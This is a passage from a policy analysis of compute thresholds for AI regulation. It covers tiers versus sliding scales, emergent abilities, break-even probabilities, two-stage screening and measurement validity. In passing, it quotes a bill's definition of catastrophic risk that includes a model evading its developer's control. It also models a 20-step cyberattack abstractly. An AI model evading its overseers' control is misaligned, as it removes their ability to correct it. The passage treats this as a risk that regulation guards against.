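Kaplow's analysis is therefore a good argument for rules over standards, but not for preferring a jump. The usual reply is that the law has to draw a line somewhere, which Kolber calls "entirely inadequate". For school zones, a legislature could add one day in prison for every foot between the sale and the outer edge of the zone. A sale right beside the school would add nearly three years, and one near the edge almost nothing.

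A misplaced line also does less harm under a smooth law, as Kolber argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021). Suppose the right speed limit for a road is 65 and the authorities set it at 60. A driver doing 64 then wrongly pays $100 under the flat fine but only $40 under the graduated one. This argument is especially strong for AI, because no one can say with confidence where extra duties should begin.

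Kolber acknowledges that smoothing has drawbacks. Establishing that someone crossed a line is cheaper than measuring how far past it they went. Fixed penalties may also give people clearer notice, and they leave officials less discretion. Some jumps are also hard to smooth: the difference between no night in prison and one night is much greater than between 999 and 1,000. AI companies face a similar jump when they hire their first compliance officer and prepare for their first audit, both of which are expensive even if the duties are light. Kolber would keep a bump if removing it made outcomes less accurate, since his aim is to reduce error.

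He also warns that lawmakers need to choose the right input before they decide how duties should scale with it. Duties that rise smoothly with compute will match risk only if risk also rises with compute.

### Tiers, sliding scales, standards and exceptions

Lawmakers can soften a sharp line in four main ways. The table compares what each one requires of a regulator and how well developers can predict their duties under it.

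| Design | What the regulator needs to know | How predictable it is | Mismatch that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp line | Which side of c each model is on | High, except close to the line | Large beside the line and far above it |
| Tiers | Which tier each model is in | High, except close to any of the lines | Smaller, but still large in an open-ended top tier |
| Sliding scale | A fairly accurate x for every covered model | High if the formula is public | Small if x tracks risk well |
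| Case-by-case standard | How risky each model is | Low until decisions accumulate | Depends on the regulator's evidence and skill |
| Line with exceptions | Which side of c each model is on, and how risky the disputed ones are | Fairly high | Fewer models on the wrong side, but the same jump |

#### Tiers

Tiers replace one large jump with several smaller ones. In the invented example, the law could require 10 units of duties above 10^25 FLOP and 20 above 10^26. A model just over 10^25 would then have almost exactly the duties it warrants, while one just under 10^26 would have about half. The FRONTIER Act's three levels work the same way.

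The post *brackets are a bad way to regulate*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a few brackets are simple to understand and administer but group very different cases together. Narrower brackets group similar cases, but lawmakers may need dozens of them, and according to the post, virtually all regulations use fewer than ten. In its example, a man who weighs 230 pounds falls into the same top bracket as a man who weighs 630 pounds. An AI law with an open-ended top tier has the same weakness, because duties stop increasing there even if risk keeps rising.

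#### Sliding scales

A sliding scale removes the jump. In *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, Fox and Goldin (2020) compare the two designs on efficiency, complexity, ease of administration and opportunities for tax planning. They conclude that sliding scales are often feasible in tax law and often serve its goals better.

Taxes are easy to scale because they are amounts of money. A law could also scale some AI duties, such as the hours of adversarial testing, the frequency of reports or a developer's contribution to the regulator's budget. The AI Act's maximum fine for large companies already rises with their turnover. Other duties are hard to scale. A company either publishes a safety framework or does not, and a partial incident report is of little use.

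A scale also changes which errors matter. Suppose a developer miscounts its compute by 20%. Under a sharp line, the error matters only if the model is close to c, where it can decide whether the duties apply at all. If duties followed R in the invented example, the same error would change any developer's duties by about 6%. Regulators would have to check more counts under the scale, but no single count would be worth a long dispute.

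A law can also set a cut-off and increase duties gradually above it, as a graduated speeding fine rises with speed above the limit. Small developers then have no duties and don't need an exact count of whatever the law measures. A company just over the line takes on only a little more work, so it has less reason to stop just short of it.

#### Case-by-case standards

A standard such as "models that pose a serious risk" lets the regulator consider everything relevant about a model. But applying it takes much more information than applying a numerical threshold, and developers cannot be sure whether they are covered until the regulator decides.

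A standard doesn't necessarily remove the jump either. Kolber's example is the American distinction between manslaughter and murder in reckless killings. In many states, a killing becomes murder when the recklessness shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Recklessness varies by degree, so jurors must still choose a point on the scale, and the phrase gives them little idea where it is. The judge ordinarily doesn't tell them what sentence would follow. An official deciding whether a risk is "serious" would be better placed, because they would at least know which duties follow.

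Uncertainty about where a legal line falls may have some benefits. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, an article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, argues that an exactly known standard leads people to behave alike even when their circumstances differ. If they are unsure where the standard lies, their behaviour varies more, which can be better for society. An AI developer unsure whether it is covered might likewise take precautions that fit its own model. It might also spend money on lawyers or move its release to another country.

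#### A line with exceptions on both sides

The EU's AI Act uses a numerical threshold but allows exceptions. Developers of models above it can contest the classification, and the regulator can designate models below it. The regulator can therefore reserve detailed study for doubtful cases, and most developers can still predict which rules will apply to them.

The two kinds of exception are unlikely to work equally well. A company above the line has money at stake and knows its own model, so it will argue for an exemption if it has a case. A company below the line has no reason to draw attention to a dangerous model, so the Commission has to find out about it without the company's help. Exceptions also don't reduce the jump in duties, because a company still has either all of the extra duties or none of them.

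### Does AI risk rise smoothly?

A comment on the LessWrong post about brackets gives a reason to keep some sharp jumps. If a person with 499 grams of cocaine is a heavy user and a person with 500 grams is a distributor, a sharp increase in penalties at 500 grams makes sense. But there is no comparable difference between 4,999 grams and five kilograms. On this view, duties should increase sharply where the danger does, so it matters whether AI models become dangerous gradually or suddenly.

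From 2022, researchers debated whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were "emergent", absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Performance on these tasks stayed close to random guessing up to some critical scale, then rose well above it. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 such abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). These abilities included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. This worried safety researchers, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), because Ganguli and colleagues had argued in 2022 that dangerous capabilities might appear just as suddenly.

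In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the jumps might result from how researchers scored the tests. Many tests count an answer as correct only if it matches the right one exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such all-or-nothing scores can jump while the probability of getting each token (a word or part of a word) right improves smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then p^10. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and then 0.99, the share of perfect answers rises from 11% to 35% and then 90%. A researcher who counted only perfect answers might report a breakthrough even though p had improved steadily.

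Later work found that this explains some of the jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the explanation on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, rather than marking answers right or wrong. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. Both measures are continuous, yet both improved abruptly once pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. Because the threshold is a level of loss, it does not translate directly into a number of FLOP.

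*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance improved suddenly, got worse with scale, was noisy, changed direction or showed no trend. These results are better evidence that progress is hard to predict than that it is sudden. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularities but do not eliminate them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes extrapolation from smaller models as a continuing challenge.

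The survey by Berti and colleagues suggests how both sides can be right. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, while scores across a large population of models rise gradually. R(x) is an average, so it can rise smoothly even if each model either has a dangerous ability or lacks it. Suppose 10% of models at one scale have the ability and 60% have it at ten times the scale. Expected harm can still rise smoothly between those two points. A legislator who sets a compute cut-off in advance has only the average to go on, whereas a regulator can test a finished model to find out which group it belongs to.

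Reported jumps in capability do not provide an obvious compute cut-off, because they occur at different scales for different tasks and researchers often could not predict them from smaller models.

### How gradual skill can produce sudden harm

Schaeffer's argument is about how researchers measure ability, but harm can still rise abruptly. An exact-match test may be a misleading way to track a model's progress in arithmetic, but many harmful projects really are all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has not broken in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a pass-or-fail outcome can jump from 0 to 1 when a smoothly rising score crosses the level the task requires.

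If a cyberattack has 20 necessary steps and a model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, the model's chance of finishing the whole attack unaided is p^20.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Between the second row and the last, skill at each step improves by a tenth and the chance of completing the attack rises almost sevenfold. The curve is continuous but so steep that a regulator could easily mistake it for a sudden jump.

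The change can be sharper still if the model is held back by a single step. Suppose that a model succeeds at 19 of the steps with probability 0.99 and always fails at the remaining one. Its chance of completing the attack alone is zero, however much it improves on the other 19. If a new model can do the missing step nine times out of ten, the chance rises to 74%. Before the new model, every attack needed a human expert for that step, so the supply of experts limited the number of attacks. With it, people without that expertise can launch attacks too, and the main limit is how many copies of the model they can afford to run.

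The assumption of independent steps is crude, and real attackers can try again. A model with a 1.2% chance per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts, if failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed. Retries move the steep part of the curve to a lower level of skill. Good defences move it the other way, by making one of the steps harder or by detecting an attacker after the first few failures. The point at which expected harm starts to rise steeply therefore depends on the task, the model's tools and the defences, as well as on training compute.

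## How should the cut-off be chosen?

Nobody can say in advance where risk begins to rise steeply, so any cut-off will cover some models that do not warrant oversight (false positives) and leave out some that do (false negatives). A lower cut-off produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and a higher one does the reverse. The best cut-off therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

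### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a model warrants oversight, given what the regulator knows about it. Let C_FP be the loss from covering a model needlessly and C_FN the loss from leaving out one that warrants oversight. Both are measured relative to a correct decision, which has zero loss. The regulator errs with probability 1 − p if it covers the model and p if it leaves it out.

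```
expected cost of covering    = (1 − p) × C_FP
expected cost of leaving out = p × C_FN

cover if   (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN
that is,   p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)
```

Elkan derives this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The cut-off depends only on how harmful it is to miss a model that warrants oversight, relative to covering one that does not. If the two errors are equally harmful, the law should cover models that are at least 50% likely to warrant oversight. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the figure falls to 1%. It can therefore make sense to cover a model that is almost certainly harmless, just as a bank in Elkan's example can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

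Medicine has the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor who cannot test any further should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with C_FN and H with C_FP gives the formula above.

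They also break the benefit down into the harm the disease would do and the share of it that treatment prevents. For AI, this becomes:

```
break-even p = cost of the duties
               / (harm from a dangerous model × share the duties prevent)
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the duties cost $5 million per model, that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage, and that the duties would prevent a tenth of that damage. The duties then break even if a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. If they would prevent only a hundredth, the break-even chance is 5%. The cost of missing a dangerous model is therefore the damage that oversight would have prevented minus the cost of the oversight, which is much less than the cost of the disaster.

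### From a probability to a number of operations

The formula gives a probability, but a compute threshold is set in FLOP. If p rises with training compute, the best cut-off is the amount of compute at which p reaches the break-even probability. The curve in this table is invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Probability that a model warrants oversight | Covering it pays if a miss costs at least |
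|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1% | 99 times a needless inclusion |
| 10^25 | 4% | 24 times |
| 10^26 | 20% | 4 times |
| 10^27 | 50% | the same |

A legislator who puts the ratio at 24 would choose 10^25, and one who puts it at 4 would choose 10^26, even if they agreed on every fact about AI. The tenfold gap between the European and American cut-offs could reflect such a difference in the ratio, or a difference in the duties they trigger. The method depends on how well compute predicts risk, because if p did not change with compute, it would cover either every model or none.

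*Training Compute Thresholds* and other work give reasons to set the line lower than such a curve suggests. Developers can improve a model after its main training run, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter, estimates that the gain from current methods is equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. A regulator could allow for this with a safety buffer. The article also suggests a lower line for open-source models, at least for some duties, because other people can train them further and nobody can recall them after release. In the formula, a miss therefore counts for more when the model is open.

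### A worked example

Suppose that there are 200 models and that 10 of them warrant oversight. All the numbers are invented.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, and warranted oversight | 9 | 6 |
| Covered needlessly (false positives) | 40 | 4 |
| Left out, but warranted oversight (false negatives) | 1 | 4 |
| Left out correctly | 150 | 186 |

```
cost of the low cut-off  = 40 × C_FP + 1 × C_FN
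cost of the high cut-off =  4 × C_FP + 4 × C_FN

the low one is better if   36 × C_FP < 3 × C_FN
that is,                   C_FN > 12 × C_FP
```

The break-even formula gives the same answer. Moving from the high cut-off to the low one adds 39 models, of which 3, or 1 in 13, warrant oversight. If missing a model that warrants oversight is 12 times as bad as including one that doesn't, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 12), which is also 1 in 13.

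The calculation has to use only the 39 models that the low cut-off adds. The most dangerous models raise the average for all 49 models above the low cut-off, and the high cut-off would have caught most of them anyway. Of the 49, 9 warrant oversight, or about 1 in 5. A regulator who used that average would conclude that the low cut-off is worthwhile once a miss is about 4.4 times as bad as a needless inclusion, which is too low a ratio.

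Counting correct decisions is misleading too. The high cut-off sorts 192 of the 200 models correctly and the low one only 159. A law that covered no models would sort 190 correctly, more than the low cut-off, while missing every dangerous model. This happens because the count gives missing a dangerous model the same weight as covering one that isn't dangerous.

### Compute as a first filter

Pistillo and colleagues, like Bommasani and colleagues, argue that a compute threshold should be only "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Compute suits this role because it is known early, and developers of the most advanced models can't easily cut it without making their models worse. Outsiders could also verify it after training, for instance from the chip-hours that cloud companies already record for billing. Compute is also expensive, so those who use the most of it can usually afford to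 comply.

According to the same article, evaluations of what a model can do are more closely related to risk, but they cost more, follow no standard method and come only after training. Regulators can therefore use compute first, as the cheaper measure, and evaluations second. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute as a useful pre-screen at the training stage but adds that it does not govern what happens to a model afterwards.

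Suppose every model above the cut-off in the worked example is evaluated. The evaluation keeps 90% of the models that warrant oversight and clears 75% of the false alarms. Heavy duties apply only to the models it keeps. Fractions in the table are averages.

| | Low cut-off, then evaluation | High cut-off, then evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Models evaluated | 49 | 10 |
| Heavy duties, warranted | 8.1 | 5.4 |
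| Heavy duties, needless | 10 | 1 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The comparison between the two cut-offs changes if an evaluation costs a tenth as much as needless heavy duties. With C_FP, the cost of needless heavy duties, set to 1, M is both the cost of a miss and the ratio of that cost to C_FP.

```
low cut-off, then evaluation  = 4.9 + 10 + 1.9 × M
high cut-off, then evaluation = 1.0 +  1 + 4.6 × M

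the low one is better if M > 4.8
```

Without the evaluation, the low cut-off was worthwhile only if a miss was more than 12 times as bad as a needless inclusion. With the evaluation, that ratio falls to 4.8. False positives are tolerable at the screening stage because 30 of the 40 harmless models caught there only have to go through an evaluation.

The evaluation also makes mistakes, clearing on average 0.9 of the nine dangerous models that the low cut-off caught. If a miss is more than about 28 times as bad as a needless inclusion, the regulator would do better to put heavy duties on all 49 models at once.

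Doctors face the same choice. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds in medical practice, a lower one for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without a test. With the figures above and M at 12, the corresponding lines for AI models are:

```
evaluate the model if
p × 0.9 × 12 ≥ 0.1 + (1 − p) × 0.25       so p ≥ 3.2%

apply heavy duties without an evaluation if
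(1 − p) × 0.75 ≤ 0.1 + p × 0.1 × 12       so p ≥ 33%
```

The first condition is an instance of a general rule from *Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2013). When an authority decides what future conduct to permit, as in licensing or drug approval, it should go on to a second stage if the expected gain from stopping harmful conduct exceeds the expected loss from wrongly stopping harmless conduct plus the cost of the stage itself. A second stage is most attractive when it costs little and is likely to change the decisions that should be changed. Kaplow notes that the prospect of a drug review also discourages some companies from developing drugs, both good and bad. The example leaves out any such effect on AI developers.

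The second-stage evaluation tests only models above the low cut-off, so however good it is, it can catch at most 9 of the 10 dangerous models. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress has warned that thresholds based on compute costs could mislabel harmless systems and overlook smaller models with real risks. A second stage can clear the harmless systems, but it cannot catch the smaller models that the cut-off misses. Covering those requires another route, such as the European Commission's power to designate models below the cut-off.

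### Light duties and heavy duties

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) applies this reasoning to legislation, arguing that a crude proxy for risk should trigger only duties that are light and easy to reverse, while duties that are heavier and harder to reverse need a better proxy. Under the break-even formula, a small probability of danger is enough to justify light duties because their C_FP is low. If a miss does 1,000 units of harm and a needless report does 1, the report is worth requiring at a probability of 0.1%. A ban on release that does 500 units of harm when needless requires 33%. Compute is much more likely to meet the 0.1% standard than the 33% one.

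American environmental regulators work this way, according to the same paper. They first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carry out a thorough ecological risk assessment only if it does.

*Training Compute Thresholds* accepts two exceptions to this principle. The first is for a few precautionary measures based on compute alone, such as protection against theft during training, provided that developers can drop them if the model turns out to be safe. The second is for heavier duties where the threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies, such as requiring the largest providers of computing power to check who their customers are.

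Relying on the second stage is reasonable only if the tests are thorough enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same cost-ratio rule to the decision to release a model. In its example, a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and regards releasing an unsafe one as 100 times worse than a needless delay. If an unsafe model does harm in one test in a hundred, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure. If it does harm in one test in ten thousand, the regulator needs at least 92,097, which is out of reach of existing practice, according to the paper. It is therefore realistic to assume that an evaluation keeps 90% of dangerous models when failures are frequent, but optimistic when they are rare.

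### The case for sparing most developers

In the worked example, the high cut-off exempts 190 of the 200 models and the low one exempts 151. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the months after the veto of SB 1047, presents exempting most models as the main argument for compute thresholds. Some critics of the bill wanted regulators to assess a model's actual risks and ignore its size. According to the article, this would require costly tests on every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford them. With a cut-off near the frontier, only a few of the largest developers would have to test their models, and they would face restrictions only if the tests found something dangerous.

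A higher threshold also leaves regulators with fewer models to check. Only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017. Pistillo and colleagues think a threshold that low is unwarranted now that so many more models exceed it, because smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks.

The strength of this argument for a high cut-off depends on the cost of compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects compliance costs to be a small fraction of development costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated them at 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment for models of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, under the strictest version of the AI Act then under discussion. Supporters of thresholds often cite low costs to show that large developers can bear the duties, but low costs also weaken the case for exempting other developers.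 The formula gives a lower cut-off when covering a model needlessly costs little, and The Future Society did recommend stricter duties for models of 10^24 FLOP.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said on 30 November 2026 that a proposed cut-off of 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. That is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In October he wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic with this cut-off would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But if the bill keeps the financial tests in Anthropic's published framework, start-ups below both dollar thresholds would remain exempt regardless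 of how much compute they used.

Distance from the frontier is also not enough to justify raising a cut-off. In 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* placed models of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP at the frontier. It described a cut-off below the frontier as very cautious and the most likely to cover harmless models, and one above it as likely to miss some dangerous models. By Sacks's figure, 10^25 is now far below the frontier. But a model that could help someone attack a power grid in 2024 is no less dangerous because a rival has since trained a larger one. Better defences would justify a higher cut-off, as would tests and experience showing that models of this size are safe, or evidence that the duties cost small developers more than The Future Society estimated.

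### What nobody can estimate

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that thresholds balance risk reduction against beneficial innovation. To find that balance, a regulator would have to know the quantities in the formula, but it cannot obtain three of them.

One unknown is the base rate, the share of models that warrant oversight. The example assumed 10 in 200, but no regulator has a list of which models do, and it is much easier to show by evaluation that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. The choice of cut-off is sensitive to the base rate. If only 2 of the 200 models warranted oversight, and each cut-off still caught the same share of dangerous and harmless models, the low cut-off would be better only if missing a dangerous model were more than about 62 times as bad as including a harmless one, up from 12 times.

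The cost of a rare catastrophe is just as uncertain. Insurers can price car crashes because there are millions of them, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to average. If a needless inclusion costs $1 million, the break-even probability is 1% when a miss costs $100 million and 0.01% when it costs $10 billion. More data would not fully settle where to set the cut-off, because people who weigh benefits and harms differently can reach different thresholds from the same evidence, as Djulbegovic and colleagues point out for patients.

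Forgone innovation is hard to value because a product that a company never built does not appear in its accounts. Even the time spent on paperwork is hard to estimate. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* compares estimates for California's rules on risk assessment. The official estimate was 120 hours in the first year, while two language models acting as compliance officers estimated 400 to 580. Simulated officers are weak evidence of the time required, but a gap this large shows that a single estimate is not very reliable. None of these figures includes the value of forgone innovation, such as a delayed medicine or an abandoned start-up.

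A legislature can still use the formula in reverse to find the assumptions behind a proposed cut-off. In the worked example, anyone who prefers the high cut-off to the low one is judging that a miss does less harm than 12 needless inclusions. Opponents can dispute that number or the 10 in 200. Lighter duties make the choice less sensitive to both numbers, because a needless inclusion then does so little harm that a low cut-off remains worthwhile across a wide range of guesses.

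## What is lost when a risk is replaced by something measurable?

The break-even formula requires a regulator to relate training compute to the probability that a model warrants oversight. Nobody can observe that probability, so a cut-off in FLOP depends on assumptions about how computation leads to harm. Social scientists developed measurement theory to deal with the same difficulty in studying intelligence and democracy. It helps researchers separate the assumptions behind a proxy and test them one at a time.

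### Constructs, proxies and validity

A construct is something that a researcher or regulator cares about but nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from observable properties such as income, education and occupation. Operationalization means defining a procedure that represents the construct as a number. The simplest procedure uses one observable property as a proxy. Using income as a proxy for socioeconomic status assumes that people with the same income have the same status, which is wrong for a wealthy artist who earns little.

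A measure is reliable if it gives similar results each time it is applied to something that hasn't changed. It is valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York City teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, far too large a change to reflect his teaching. Training compute could be much more reliable than that. But even if every auditor got the same total for a training run, that total could still be a poor guide to danger.

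An invalid proxy can do harm even when the numbers are accurate. Some American health care providers used software to select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The software predicted each patient's future costs and used them as a measure of need. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. As Jacobs and Wallach describe, Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, because Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs. More accurate cost data would not have helped, because the error was in using cost to measure need. Likewise, an exact FLOP count cannot make up for a weak link between FLOP and danger.

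Researchers cannot compare a proxy with the true value of a construct, so they have to test it indirectly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) describes the approach of Cronbach and Meehl, who used theory to work out what a measure should correlate with and what it should be distinct from. For training compute, the main checks would be:

- Content validity: does compute cover everything that makes a model dangerous? It leaves out the training data, the safeguards and who can use the model.
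- Convergent validity: do models with more compute also rank higher on other measures of danger, such as expert tests of how much they help with weapons?
- Discriminant validity: does compute partly measure something else, such as the developer's wealth?
- Predictive validity: do models above the cut-off go on to cause more serious harm? For catastrophes, there is no record to check.
- Consequential validity: what happens once a law relies on the measure? Developers might, for example, change how they train.

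Validity is a matter of degree, so no proxy passes or fails outright. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that measurements used for high-stakes purposes should meet a higher standard of evidence.

### From catastrophe to compute

Wallach and colleagues recommend defining a vague concept explicitly before choosing an instrument to measure it, so that people can debate what the concept should include separately from how to measure it. The FRONTIER Act has such a definition. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not otherwise publicly available; a cyberattack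 or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A compute cut-off is three substitutions away from this definition, and each one adds an assumption.

| Substitution | Assumption it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability for catastrophic potential | Models that can help to cause a catastrophe are the ones likely to do so | Safeguards, access, users' intentions, society's defences |
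| General capability for dangerous capability | Models that are better overall are also better at dangerous tasks | Specialised models, and general ones that lack dangerous knowledge |
| Training compute for general capability | Models trained with more compute are better overall | Data quality, better algorithms, computation used when the model runs |

Using capability as a stand-in for catastrophic potential ignores a model's circumstances, such as who has access to it. If a developer keeps one copy of a model on a guarded server and publishes another for anyone to download, both copies have the same capabilities, but a terrorist can use only the second.

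General capability is a weak guide to how dangerous a specialised model is. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite scoring poorly on general tests. Gupta and Reddie (2026) give military examples in *The LLM Mirage*. Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, and a dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training models to locate radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. These examples also show why the risk has to be defined first. A targeting model that a soldier supervises falls outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so anyone who objects that the bill misses it is disputing the definition as well as the measure.

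Estimating a model's general capability from compute relies on scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance. Caputo (2025) explains that these laws let regulators predict roughly what kind of advance a training run will produce, but also reports increasing evidence that developers are moving away from the kind of training the laws describe.

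Moderate losses at each step add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each quantity in the chain has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, that the relationships are linear, and that each quantity depends only on the one before it.

```
correlation of compute with catastrophic potential
    = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

share of the variation that compute accounts for
    = 0.51^2 = 0.26
```

Even with three strong links, compute would then account for only about a quarter of the differences in catastrophic potential. The share would probably be even lower among models close to the cut-off, because they have similar compute and differ mainly in other ways. Similarly, height predicts basketball ability better in the general population than among professional players.

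The EU's AI Act contains a version of this chain. It defines systemic risk by harm and high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training compute exceeds a threshold. None of these steps tests for dangerous capability, since a model can match the most advanced ones without being able to do anything especially harmful. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities alone should therefore not be enough, and that a model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. But the Commission's guidelines expect a provider that contests the presumption to argue from capabilities, which leaves the assumed link between capability and risk largely unexamined.

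A law can avoid some assumptions by basing its threshold on something closer to harm. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a US bill, would define a frontier model by its capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) starts with expected harm. For each scenario, it separates the harm that would happen anyway from the harm that AI adds, and works out how test scores should change the estimate. This approach still needs assumptions, but it makes them explicit, so others can challenge them.

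### Four kinds of quantity and three practical tests

A regulator needs a metric that is practical to use as well as valid. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidate metrics into four families, based on whether they describe the developer, the resources used to build the model, the model itself or its impact. They also propose three practical tests: when the metric becomes known, how well it can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies these tests to one metric from each family.

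| Family | Example | When is it known? | How well can anyone measure it? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Annual revenue | After each financial year, whatever the company is training | Well, under existing accounting rules | Yes, from audited accounts |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly well, though new training methods complicate the count | Possibly, through whoever runs or monitors the data centre |
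| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust | Yes, if they have access to the model |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Well for a hosted service, poorly for a model that anyone can download | Partly, with the company's records or market monitoring |

The quantities closest to harm tend to become known last, because a company has to raise money, buy computation, train a model, release it and gain users before the model can cause widespread harm. Measuring later in this sequence leaves less to predict, but also less time to act. An early measurement is not necessarily useful, though. Revenue is known before training, but it is a weaker indicator than the compute budget of what a model will be able to do.

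Verification matters because a company that alone decides whether a law covers it may decide that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as evidence that letting companies decide this themselves can lead to widespread non-compliance. A model's evaluation score can be easier to verify than its training compute, since an outside laboratory with access to the model can repeat the evaluation, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's hardware. The size of a training dataset may be impossible to check, because outsiders seldom see the data.

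### Matching the measure to the purpose

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with the law's purpose. If a legislature wants to encourage start-ups, it can exempt companies with low revenue or few employees. If it wants to prevent the misuse of a particular capability, it can use test results for that capability. If it is concerned about large-scale disruption, it can measure how widely and for what purposes people rely on a model. If practical difficulties then force a compromise, the legislature will at least know what it has given up.

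Several AI laws have more than one purpose. California's compute cut-off picks out models that might be dangerous, and its $500 million revenue cut-off picks out companies that can afford the fuller duties. Revenue is a poor proxy for danger, but that doesn't matter if the revenue test is meant to measure ability to pay. However, the fuller duties apply only to companies that meet both cut-offs, so a start-up with a very dangerous model and little revenue does not have to write a safety framework. The test of affordability therefore limits the law's protection against catastrophe.

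The purpose-matching principle also explains why the California report advises against generic tests of company size. A head-count test would miss small developers such as DeepSeek, and it might treat Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as fairly small businesses. Their number of employees is a poor measure of their models' influence.

The report also advises against using compute alone. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and video, use vastly different amounts of compute. Improvements in algorithms may require frequent changes to the cut-off. Compute does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless consider it perhaps the most attractive measure in the cost family, because dataset size and monetary cost are harder to compare across developers.

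Opinion on compute thresholds remains divided despite this advice. The draft of the California report drew more than 60 responses. Of those that discussed compute thresholds, some called them useful and necessary and others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly, but all agreed that the thresholds have significant flaws. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) finds a similar split in the research literature among those who favour well-designed compute thresholds, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only alongside measures closer to risk.

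### Regulating companies instead of models

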